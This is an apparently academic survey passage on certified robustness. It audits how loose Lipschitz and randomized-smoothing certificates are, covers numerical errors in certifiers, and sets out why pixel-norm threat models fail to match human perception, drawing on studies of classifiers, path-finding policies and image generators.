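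Running an attack several times from random starting points also makes it stronger, but it can still miss more damaging perturbations. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained policies that steer four agents across a small grid. Running a ten-step attack from five starting points instead of one lowered the agents' success rate by a further 3 to 8 percentage points. An undefended policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time against the five-start attack with perturbations of up to 0.2, but Ahmed reports that a single attack step of the same size cut its success rate to 2.5%. This is probably because both attacks are designed to change an agent's next action, and the attack that does this best isn't necessarily the one that stops the team from reaching its goals.

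### Finding where the slack comes from

To locate the slack, replace one ingredient of the bound at a time with a tighter value and see how much the bound falls. Here is a model simple enough to do this exactly. It computes a number h(x) from its input and outputs

½h + z₁ cos h + z₂ sin h,

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals. The two noise terms add up to a standard normal whatever h is, so W1 is half the change in h. Suppose h has slope 1 around x and slope 3 in a region far from any real data, and the product of its layer norms is 6. Sharing the noise gives an average output change of 0.90 per unit of h for small perturbations.

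| Bound on W1 per unit of perturbation | Value | What the next row removes |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product and shared noise | 5.4 | A factor of 2 from multiplying layer norms |
| True global constant of h and shared noise | 2.7 | A factor of 3 from an input that never occurs |
| Slope of h near x and shared noise | 0.90 | A factor of 1.8 from a poor coupling |
| True W1 | 0.5 | |

The certificate is about 11 times too large, mostly because of the steep region far from the data. A local certificate would remove the looseness from that region without changing the model. With a real network, nobody knows the true global constant, but the gap between the largest sampled gradient and the certified constant often shows where to focus improvements.

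A certificate needs a separate test over long horizons, because its bound can be tight at the first step and extremely loose later. In the earlier control example, bounding the environment and the policy separately gave a constant of 1.9 per step, although the true closed-loop constant was 0.5.

| Steps | Certified drift, in units of ε | Largest true drift, in units of ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
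| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 1.36 | 14 |
| 20 | 290,000 | 1.40 | 210,000 |

Plotting the ratio against the number of steps shows by step 5 that the certificate is loose, and the ratio's steady growth suggests that the per-step constant is the cause. A test of only one step would miss this, because the certificate looks exact there.

A certificate can also be loose because it covers kinds of change that the user doesn't expect. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) bounded a classifier's error when its data distribution shifts by a given amount. They generated 100,000 random changes in how often each class occurs and found errors clearly below the bound. They suggest this is because random changes rarely hit the worst case and because the bound also covers shifts other than changes in class frequency.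 With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, it would be easy to compute the worst change in class frequencies directly, which would show how much of the gap comes from each reason.

### Why samples alone can't measure W1

Estimating W1 directly from samples works badly when outputs have many dimensions. The direct estimate runs the model n times on each input, pairs the two sets of outputs so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible, and uses that average as W1.

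Suppose the outputs are spread evenly over a cube in d dimensions and we sample n of them. A ball of radius r has a volume proportional to r^d, so n balls centred on the samples can't cover most of the cube until r is roughly n^(−1/d). Most of the cube therefore lies at least about that far from every sample, so the W1 distance between the samples and their distribution can't be much smaller. For d above 2, this distance does fall at the rate n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 8 times in three dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about 10^30 times in a hundred.

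The estimate is also too high on average. For example, if two sets of 10,000 samples come from the same standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image), the true W1 is zero. But two random samples are about 78 apart, and even the closest of 10,000 candidates is about 75 away, so the estimate can't fall much below 75. An auditor who trusted it would reject a valid certificate with a bound of 1.

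Two other measurements avoid this problem because they average one number per run, so their error after n runs falls as 1/√n in any dimension. One uses the test function f from above. If f takes values in an interval of length B, then after n runs on each input the measured difference exceeds the true one by more than B√(ln 100/n) with probability at most 1%. With 10,000 runs on each input, this margin is 0.021B. The auditor has to choose x′ and f before measuring on fresh random draws, since reusing the draws would favour a choice whose measured difference was large by chance.

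Comparing means can miss a change in spread. If the output goes from a standard normal to a normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the mean doesn't change, but W1 is 0.80. The auditor can instead sort the values of f from each input and match them in order to estimate W1 between the two distributions of f. That distance is never more than W1 between the full outputs. The estimate runs slightly high, so the auditor needs to subtract an allowance for sampling error before using it as a lower bound.

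The other measurement runs the model on x and x′ with the same noise and averages the distance between the outputs. The average estimates an upper bound on W1 for that pair. If no two outputs are more than D apart, adding 0.015D to the average of 10,000 runs gives an upper bound that fails with probability at most 1%. This bound doesn't cover other perturbations in the ball. Even testing a million of them wouldn't certify the whole ball, because an untested perturbation could shift the outputs more. Sampled gradients can't certify a Lipschitz constant for the same reason.

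| Measurement | Bounds from | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Above | Every allowed perturbation |
| Shared-noise average | Above | The tested pair |
| Test function | Below | The tested pair, and so also S |
| Cheapest pairing of separate samples | Neither side usefully in high dimension | The tested pair |

If the shared-noise average is close to the lower bound from the test function, the auditor knows W1 for that pair to within the small gap and can rule out the coupling as a source of slack. If the two are far apart, the coupling or the test function is poor, and the auditor needs a better coupling or a better test function to find out which.

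### Large bounds and similar faces

Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, compared theoretical bounds with real outputs for flow generators trained on photographs of faces. They perturbed the training rather than the input. For example, they discarded half of the training images and measured how far the new model's outputs moved. Their results therefore don't certify stability to input changes, but the theorem they used contains the same Grönwall factor. The theorem bounds the W2 distance between a model's outputs and the ideal distribution by that factor times the root-mean-square error in the model's velocity.

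The bounds ranged from 1,470 for the model trained on all the data to 1,700 for a model trained without half of the clusters of similar images. Comparing two models requires adding their bounds, which gives about 3,000. By comparison, Briq and colleagues found that two ideal paths starting from unrelated noise are only about 80 apart on average.

When two models started from the same noise, a face-recognition network gave their outputs an average similarity of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.37 for random pairs. Retraining on the full data with a different random seed gave 0.80, so discarding half the images made about as much difference as training again. These scores show that a bound of 3,000 is compatible with two models that produce nearly the same faces, but they don't yield a slack factor because a similarity score can't be converted into a W2 distance.

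The bound would be weak even without the exponential factor that Briq and colleagues blame. They put this factor at 24.29, and dividing 1,470 by it still leaves about 60. The rest is the velocity error, which they measured against a formula that would reproduce the training images exactly. A network has to depart from this formula to generate new faces, so the bound includes some error that the model needs to be useful.

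The factor of 24.29 isn't a sound upper bound either. Briq and colleagues computed it from the median steepness of the velocity field at the points they tested, but a certificate must use the maximum. They also used power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. A valid bound would therefore be even looser than the published ones. If the correct constant were twice as large throughout, the factor would be 24.29², or about 590.

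Briq and colleagues isolated the effect of a poor coupling in one experiment. Their generators work on compressed images, so they flipped the sign of every number in the compressed training images, then undid the flip on the outputs. The average similarity under shared noise fell to 0.32, no higher than for random pairs. But because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the ideal generator for the flipped data produces exactly the same images from −z as the ideal generator for the original data produces from z. An auditor who looked only at shared-noise runs would mistakenly conclude that the distribution of faces had changed completely.

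### When Wasserstein certificates become vacuous

Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with two certificates for populations that shift by a limited Wasserstein distance. They used synthetic Gaussian data, small neural networks, and shifts that moved every data point by the same vector. For very small shifts, all three bounds were close to the true loss. As the shift grew, the certificate by Sinha and colleagues soon became vacuous. Both Wasserstein certificates got looser as networks became wider or deeper, because they depend on Lipschitz constants of the network or its gradient.

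Weber and colleagues avoid this by measuring the shift with the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how much two distributions overlap. Computing their bound requires only the loss's mean, variance and largest possible value. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a Hellinger shift of 0.1 can raise its error rate to at most about 13%.

The Hellinger distance is not a general replacement for the Wasserstein distance. For Gaussian data, small shifts give small Hellinger distances, and a distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving every point by 0.28 standard deviations. But changing every pixel in a fixed collection of photographs by a tiny amount leaves no image in common with the original collection. The Hellinger distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, while the Wasserstein distance stays tiny. The comparison favours Weber and colleagues' method partly because the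 data were smooth.

### Certified and attacked accuracy

Image classifiers are usually measured by the share of test images that they classify correctly and that are either certified at a given radius or still classified correctly under attack. In January 2026, *LipNeXt* reported the best certified results for Lipschitz networks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled accuracies under attack for 186 models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024.

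| Data and source | Largest perturbation | Accuracy without attack | Certified or attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* | Euclidean length 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% certified |
| CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* | Euclidean length 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% certified |
| CIFAR-10, mean of 20 models, Bunzel | Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% attacked |
| CIFAR-10, best model, Bunzel | 8/255 in every value | 93.6% | 75.3% attacked |
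| ImageNet, *LipNeXt* | Euclidean length 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% certified |
| ImageNet, *LipNeXt* | Euclidean length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% certified |
| ImageNet, mean of 30 models, Bunzel | 4/255 in every value | 73.1% | 46.7% attacked |

The first and fourth rows allow changes of very different sizes, so they don't show that certified models now beat the best attacked ones. Changing each of 3,072 values by 8/255 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 0.14. The second and third rows are closer to a fair comparison, and there certified accuracy is about 20 points lower, even though the attacker in the third row can move images slightly further.

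The two rows describe different models, so those 20 points can't all be attributed to slack in the certificate. Some of the gap may arise because *LipNeXt* is easier to fool. Attacking *LipNeXt* itself at 0.42 would separate the two causes, because any image that is neither certified nor successfully attacked reflects either slack in the certificate or a weak attack.

*LipNeXt* doesn't hold the overall record for certified accuracy on ImageNet. The smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues certified 56% of test images at radius 0.5 in 2019, though they needed many runs per image instead of one.

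### Certifying one system and deploying another

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the base model. Suppose the base model returns action A everywhere except within 0.01 of x, where it returns B. Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost never lands that close to x, so the vote for A is almost unanimous and the certified radius is as large as the number of draws allows. The base model still returns B at x and A just over 0.01 away.

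Each agent in Ahmed's path-finding work sees a window of 5 by 5 cells and picks one of five moves. Ahmed computed certified radii for smoothed versions of the agents' policies, using noise with standard deviation 0.1, but smoothing cut their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The deployed policies are therefore unsmoothed, and Ahmed states that the certificate doesn't cover them.

| Training method | Success of deployed policy, no attack | Success of deployed policy, worst attack | Mean certified radius of smoothed policy |
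|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Trained under attack | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Trained under attack, radius raised during training | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Trained under attack, radius raised afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Choosing the policy with the largest certified radius would have meant choosing the one that did worst under attack, below even the ordinary policy. The smoothed policies also have little protection against the attacks in the table. A change of 0.2 in each of the 75 values an agent observes has a Euclidean length of 1.73, but 500 noise draws per observation can't certify a radius above 0.22 at Ahmed's confidence level.

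Smaller mismatches between the certified and deployed models are easier to handle. If the deployed model's output distribution is within a W1 distance η of the certified model's on every allowed input, then by the triangle inequality its output shifts by at most Lε + 2η. This covers changes such as compressing the weights after certification or moving to different software, but only if η is proved for every allowed input, not just measured on a few. Sampling settings also matter, since a lower temperature loosens a language model's softmax bound.

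### Preprocessing

A certificate for a network usually measures perturbations in the numbers the network receives, but an attacker changes the raw input. Many image systems first divide each pixel value by the standard deviation of pixel values in the training data. If that standard deviation is 0.25, every distance grows fourfold, so a certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input is only 0.125 in the raw image. Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels at least halves Euclidean distances, so it doubles the certified radius in the raw image.

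Rounding is harder to account for because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Cameras usually store each value as a multiple of 1/255. If all 3,072 readings lie halfway between two multiples, an arbitrarily small change can move every stored value by 1/255 and the whole image by 0.22. This is more than the radius of 0.14 in the *LipNeXt* results, so in the worst case the certificate gives no guarantee. If the original readings are already multiples of 1/255, rounding can at most double the change in each value, so the guarantee still holds for changes up to half the radius.

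Smoothing handles preprocessing more simply, as long as the system adds the noise to the raw input. Every later step, including rounding, then counts as part of the base model, and the proof requires no assumptions about that model.

### Rounding errors in the certifier

Certificates are theorems about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors caused by this limited precision in the published code for GloRo, a method for training certified classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the handwritten digit images in the MNIST dataset at a radius of 1.58, but an attack found far more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. In response, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a program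 against its specification.

Low-precision arithmetic makes such errors larger. The bfloat16 format, which *LipNeXt* uses for training, keeps about eight binary digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding two scores in that range can change their difference by up to 0.06. For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, this changes the certified radius by up to 0.04, which is large compared with a radius of 0.14.

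Rounding can also invalidate the constant. If each of 100 matrices should have norm 1 but has norm 1.001 after rounding, the true bound is 1.105, and a radius computed with L = 1 is about 10% too large. To be safe, the certifier should recompute the norms of the stored weights at high precision and round every intermediate result in the direction that makes the radius smaller. It must also account for rounding errors in the scores the deployed network computes.

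### Failure probability over many decisions

A system that issues 1,000 sampling-based certificates, each with a failure probability of 0.1%, could have up to a 63% chance of issuing at least one false certificate. The same applies if an attacker can submit one input 1,000 times and the system draws new noise each time.

*LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% failure rate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more noisy samples. The claim about samples is too pessimistic for Gaussian smoothing. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples that all receive the same label, the failure probability can be cut from 0.1% to 0.0001% without more samples, and the certified radius falls only from 1.91 to 1.82. At that lower failure probability, 10,000 inputs can be certified with at most a 1% chance that any certificate is false. Running the model 100,000 times per input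 remains the larger obstacle.

### What a certificate must state

A reader can judge a certificate only if it includes:

- the exact system it covers, including the weights, any added noise, the sampling settings, the preprocessing and the numerical precision;
- the input metric, the allowed perturbation size, and whether the metric applies before or after preprocessing;
- the inputs for which it holds, and for repeated decisions the number of steps and whether the attacker's budget is per step or in total;
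- the output metric and the distance between distributions, such as W1 or TV;
- the bound as a number, next to the largest value the quantity could take and the largest shift an attack has produced;
- which constants someone has proved and which are estimates;
- the probability that the certificate is false, and whether this applies to one input or to all of them together.

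## Where norms on inputs fail in high-dimensional data

For images, the input metric is usually a norm of the change δ, computed from pixel values that run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness):

‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the ℓp norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single value. The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many values change. Researchers use these measures as proxies for whether a change matters, which has no formula. The proxies can fail because a harmless change may be too large in the norm for the certificate to cover, or a change that alters the meaning may be so small that the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

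### Harmless changes that are far away

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose its left half is black and its right half white. Moving the camera by one pixel changes the 672 values in one column by 1 each, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √672, or about 26. Brightening every value by 0.05 gives a length of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19. The largest radius in *LipNeXt*'s ImageNet results was 1, so those certificates cover neither change.

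*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures two published examples in which a slight rotation and shift of a 32×32 photograph had fooled a network. The ℓ2 distance between each altered image and its original was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43. A classifier could have every CIFAR-10 certificate mentioned so far and still misclassify such images.

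### Changes of meaning that are close

Sharif and colleagues then tested the opposite case on people. In three online studies with 399 participants, each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw the originals, another saw adversarial examples made to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well.

| Data and distance from the original | Human accuracy, originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
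|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case. People saw a different digit in the images altered to mislead them, and were nearly as confident about these (4.19 on a five-point scale) as about the originals (4.47). Their confidence fell sharply on the photographs, so many errors there probably came from images that had become hard to recognise. The distances are also much larger than those in current certificates for photographs. A distance of 6 is 14 times the ℓ2 radius of 0.42 in the *LipNeXt* results. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances.

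In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used this failure to attack certified models. They call ordinary adversarial examples *sensitivity-based* because the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. In an *invariance-based* example, the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same. They used the MNIST digits, the only dataset on which models were robust to large perturbations.

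An automated attack looked for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the allowed distance. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for each norm. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of 100 digits and the hand edits succeeded on 88% of 50.

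One published classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, it keeps the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per value. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but the assumption that the right label stays the same throughout the ball is false.

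A radius of 0.4 is risky because it is close to 0.5. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have a certificate of 0.5 at two images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the invariance-based examples, although those examples involve changes larger than 0.1.

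A stochastic classifier has the same problem. Suppose a certificate limits the TV between its label distributions at x and x′ to 0.1, and people see a 3 in x and a 5 in x′. If the model answers "3" at x with probability 0.95, it must answer "3" at x′ with probability at least 0.85. For any model that satisfies this certificate, the error probabilities at the two images add up to at least 0.9.

### No single radius separates them

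Tramèr and colleagues also edited two ImageNet photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. The table compares such edits with harmless ones. Except in the pineapple row, its lengths are calculated for a 224×224 colour image.

| Change | ℓ2 length | Can it change the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a mark of 5×6 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 0.1 | 0.95 | Yes, if the mark is what matters |
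| Random sensor noise with standard deviation 1/255 | 1.5 | No |
| 8/255 in every value | 12 | Rarely |
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple | 19 | Yes |
| Every value brighter by 0.05 | 19 | No |
| Black-and-white edge moved by one pixel | 26 | No |

A radius large enough to cover the moved edge also covers the pineapple. ImageNet certificates are still far too small to cover the pineapple, but a radius of 1 already covers the first row. If the task is to find a faint, distant pedestrian, a certificate of that size can guarantee that the model's answer stays the same after someone erases the pedestrian.

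Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are closer than any input with a different label. They point out that anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. A distance can still improve on a norm without being aligned.

Pixel norms are widely used with little evidence that they match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The paper's behavioural study found no pixel norm that fits human judgments well.

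### Robust models and human judgment

The mismatch would matter less if robustness in a norm also made models classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 in every value. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two labeled differently, both with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures.

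Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' rates are less poor than they seem, because the two classifiers always disagree. Each human answer therefore matches exactly one of them, and the four rates must average 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the rest, but none did.

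Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack were no closer to human judgment. Reznik and colleagues stress that their pictures weren't confined to the norm balls used in training. The results don't contradict any norm guarantee because they concern inputs that such a guarantee doesn't cover.

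*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that training for ℓ2 robustness partly helps. It generated altered images that a network still treats like the original, and people recognised those from an ℓ2-robust network more easily than those from a standard one. But much of what the robust network ignored was specific to that network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a related attack that reverses the usual one, and reports that earlier examples of this kind transferred between ImageNet models much less well than ordinary adversarial examples. An auditor who wants to find a model's excessive invariances therefore has to search that model directly.

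### What the number of dimensions does

An ℓ2 radius of 1 on a 224×224 colour image permits a change of 1/√150,528 in every value, which is 0.66/255, less than one step in an 8-bit image. It also permits a single value to change from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 in every value, a common size in tests of ℓ∞ robustness, has an ℓ2 length of about 12. For changes that affect every pixel, the gap between the two norms grows with the size of the image.

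Distances between random points also become nearly equal as the dimension grows. Two points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are 0.33 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. For uniform points in D dimensions, the average squared distance is D/6, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. When D = 3,072, the average squared distance is 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6. The standard deviation of the distance is still 0.24, or 1% of the average. As with the random samples in the previous section, a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than any other point.

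This objection to norms is weaker for photographs than for uniform noise, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and so images vary mostly in a few directions. Salvatore and colleagues measure the effective number of directions with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. For the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class, the ratio is about 10. Distances between Gaussian points with that ratio vary by about 22%, so they can still be informative. The moved edge and the pineapple are better reasons to doubt norms.

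### Limits on smoothing

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius that depends on the noise level σ and the vote among noisy copies, but not directly on the dimension d. For p above 2, an ℓp ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r · d^(1/2 − 1/p), so dividing the ℓ2 radius by d^(1/2 − 1/p) gives a valid ℓp radius. For ℓ∞, the divisor is √d. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous draws, the ℓ2 radius is 1.91, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 8.8/255 on a 32×32 color image but only 1.3/255 on a 224×224 one. Certifying 8/255 on the larger image with the same unanimous vote would take σ = 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

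Three 2020 papers examined whether a different kind of noise could do better. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues considered noise drawn independently for each value from one symmetric, continuous distribution. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues allowed any noise, as long as the certificate works for every base classifier. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues also allowed the noise distribution to change with the input.

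| Result | What it assumes | Limit for p above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent noise with standard deviation σ; top label has probability at least ½ | Radius at most a constant times σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where the constant depends on the label probabilities |
| Blum and colleagues | One noise distribution that certifies every base classifier whose top label leads by more than δ | Noise variance in 99% of the values must grow at least like ε²d^(1 − 2/p) |
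| Yang and colleagues | The certificate uses only label probabilities | No useful certified accuracy beyond a radius of order 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |

The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses a base classifier that adds up all the values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by dε, so a change of a few times σ/√d per value is enough to overturn the vote. If the top two labels have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the theorem caps the certified radius at three times the Gaussian radius. Some noise distributions are much worse than Gaussian noise. For example, uniform noise between −b and b can't certify an ℓ∞ radius of 2b/d or more.

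Blum and colleagues show that if an allowed perturbation shifts the noise distribution by more than δ in total variation, some base classifier leads by more than δ at x but loses its lead at the perturbed input. The noise distribution must therefore stay almost the same after every allowed shift, so it has to be spread widely. For a perturbation of 8/255 on a 224×224 image and a lead of 0.5, their explicit constant requires noise with a root mean square of at least 0.6 per value, about twice the standard deviation of pixel values spread evenly from black to white (0.29).

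Yang and colleagues call this evidence indirect, noting that large noise doesn't always destroy the information a classifier needs. Suppose a classifier tests whether the average value of an image is above 0.5. If the average is 0.6, changing each value by less than 0.1 can't alter the answer, whatever the dimension. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves the average of 150,528 values by only about 0.0013. An exact calculation of the top label's probability would certify the full 0.1, but an estimate from 100,000 draws certifies only 0.005, because no practical number of draws is enough to determine how close to 1 the probability is.

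Larger images can also tolerate more noise. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recalls that Cohen and colleagues made this point in defence of smoothing. If an image doubles in width and height, averaging blocks of 2×2 pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. The ℓ2 radius then doubles, and so does √d, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64, doubled σ, and got similar curves of certified accuracy. They present this as support for their theorem, but it also shows that higher resolution alone needn't reduce the ℓ∞ radius. Because the extra noise hides fine detail, doubling σ works only while the label depends on coarse features.

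A 1/√d factor in an upper bound does not by itself show that ℓ2 certificates shrink with the input dimension d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in every dimension.

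The limits apply to certificates that use label probabilities alone. A method that uses more information, such as the double-sampling approach that *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* mentions, may avoid them. A Lipschitz bound on the network itself may also avoid them. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise.

### Data near a thin subset

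Photographs occupy very little of the space of possible inputs. If the photographs in one class vary in about 20 directions out of 3,072, a random perturbation of length 1 has a component of only √(20/3,072), or 0.08, along those directions. Almost no point in a norm ball around a photograph is therefore itself a photograph.

This can inflate the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a model outputs u + 100v, and v is zero in every photograph. The constant is 1 among photographs but 100 over all inputs. A local certificate also gives 100, because even the smallest ball around a photograph contains inputs with nonzero v. In the earlier audit example, a local certificate avoided the steep region because it was far from the data. The constant of 100 is right against an attacker who can edit pixels, but it is 100 times too large if inputs change only because the scene changes. Using 1 instead would require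 a proof that every input stays on the subset where v = 0, and nobody has an exact description of that subset for real photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to a related mismatch, between the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class and real photographs of that class. They adjusted random noise until a network was 90% confident of a class, then measured the effective dimension of the resulting images. It was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension, but the dimension was still about 250 for the most robust network.

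Part of this pattern follows from the method. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of about 3,072, so if a tiny adjustment is enough to make the network confident, the adjusted inputs keep the dimension of the noise. The high dimension and the short distance then both reflect the same weakness. The experiment still shows how easily a network becomes confident about inputs that no one would recognise.

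Thin data also help explain why training doesn't prevent excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues give a model in which the true label is the sign of a feature x₁ = ±½. A second feature, x₂ = ±1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but agrees with it about 99% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ scores 99% on that dataset, even when every feature can change by up to 0.99. But it ignores a change of just over ½ in x₁ that reverses the true label, and the test data don't reveal this failure. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits, which weakens such accidental correlations, made robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network.

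### From average accuracy to one observation

A stability certificate limits how far a generator's output distribution moves, but the distribution may be wrong to begin with. Altekrüger and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that a small average error in training guarantees a small error at one particular observation, but this guarantee becomes extremely weak in high dimensions.

Let τ be the average W1 distance between the generated and correct distributions, taken over observations with n values each. Consider a ball of radius r around the observation of interest, y. If the probability density at y is a, and r is small enough for the density to stay above a/2, the ball has probability at least S_n rⁿ a/2, where S_n is the volume of the n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Some observation in the ball must then have an error of at most 2τ/(S_n rⁿ a), since otherwise the average would exceed τ. Moving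 from there to y adds at most (L + C)r, where L and C are the local Lipschitz constants of the generator and of the correct distributions. A small r makes the second term small but the first large. The best compromise gives an error proportional to

τ^(1/(n+1)).

For a training error of 0.01, this factor is:

| Values in the observation, n | 0.01^(1/(n+1)) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.955 |
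| 3,072 | 0.9985 |

The training error would have to be 10^−3,073 to bring the factor down to 0.1 for a 32×32 colour image, because high-dimensional balls have very little volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10^−3,466, and a ball needs a radius of 13 to have a volume of 1. The accurate observation in the proof may therefore look nothing like y.

The bound also weakens for improbable observations. In the version that holds for every τ up to 1, halving the density a multiplies one term by 2^(n+1), which is 4 for a single number and about 10^925 for the image. Altekrüger and colleagues conclude that one can't generally expect a good guarantee for observations unlike the training data. When they extend the theorem to attacks, a becomes the density at the perturbed observation, so an attacker who moves the input away from the data also weakens the guarantee.

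Keeping r fixed avoids the exponent, but then part of the bound stays the same however small τ becomes. Altekrüger and colleagues describe the theorem as a worst-case bound that isn't always practical. A generator may be far more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but a low average loss isn't enough to show this for a single image. The stability bound in their Lemma 1 doesn't depend on n in this way, except through any effect n has on the Lipschitz constant.

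### What norms are good for

An ℓ2 change of 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each value by 0.64/255. No one would label the photograph differently after such a change, so a classifier that does has a clear defect. Any robust model should pass this minimal test on small norm balls, though the test doesn't cover rotations, lighting and much else. The radius ε has to suit the task. Where a few faint pixels decide the answer, the person writing the certificate should measure the norm of the smallest change that erases them and keep ε below it. Norms can also be computed without human judges, and the methods for bounding Lipschitz constants depend on them.

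Norms on inputs work best when the input is a short list of physical measurements with known errors. A CartPole policy takes four numbers as input: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Dividing each by its sensor's typical error puts them on a common scale, so a radius of 3 allows any single reading to shift by up to three times that error.

A norm also suits sensor noise in images, but the radius has to grow with the image. Independent noise with standard deviation 1/255 has length about 1.5 on a 224×224 colour image, and this length varies so little that a certificate of radius 1 almost never covers the noise. A radius of 1.6 is large enough, but the certificate must then also cover the worst perturbation of that length, and random noise typically changes a linear score by only about 1/388 as much. If noise is the only concern, a guarantee that holds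 with high probability over the noise is much easier to obtain.

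## Replacing the norm with another input metric

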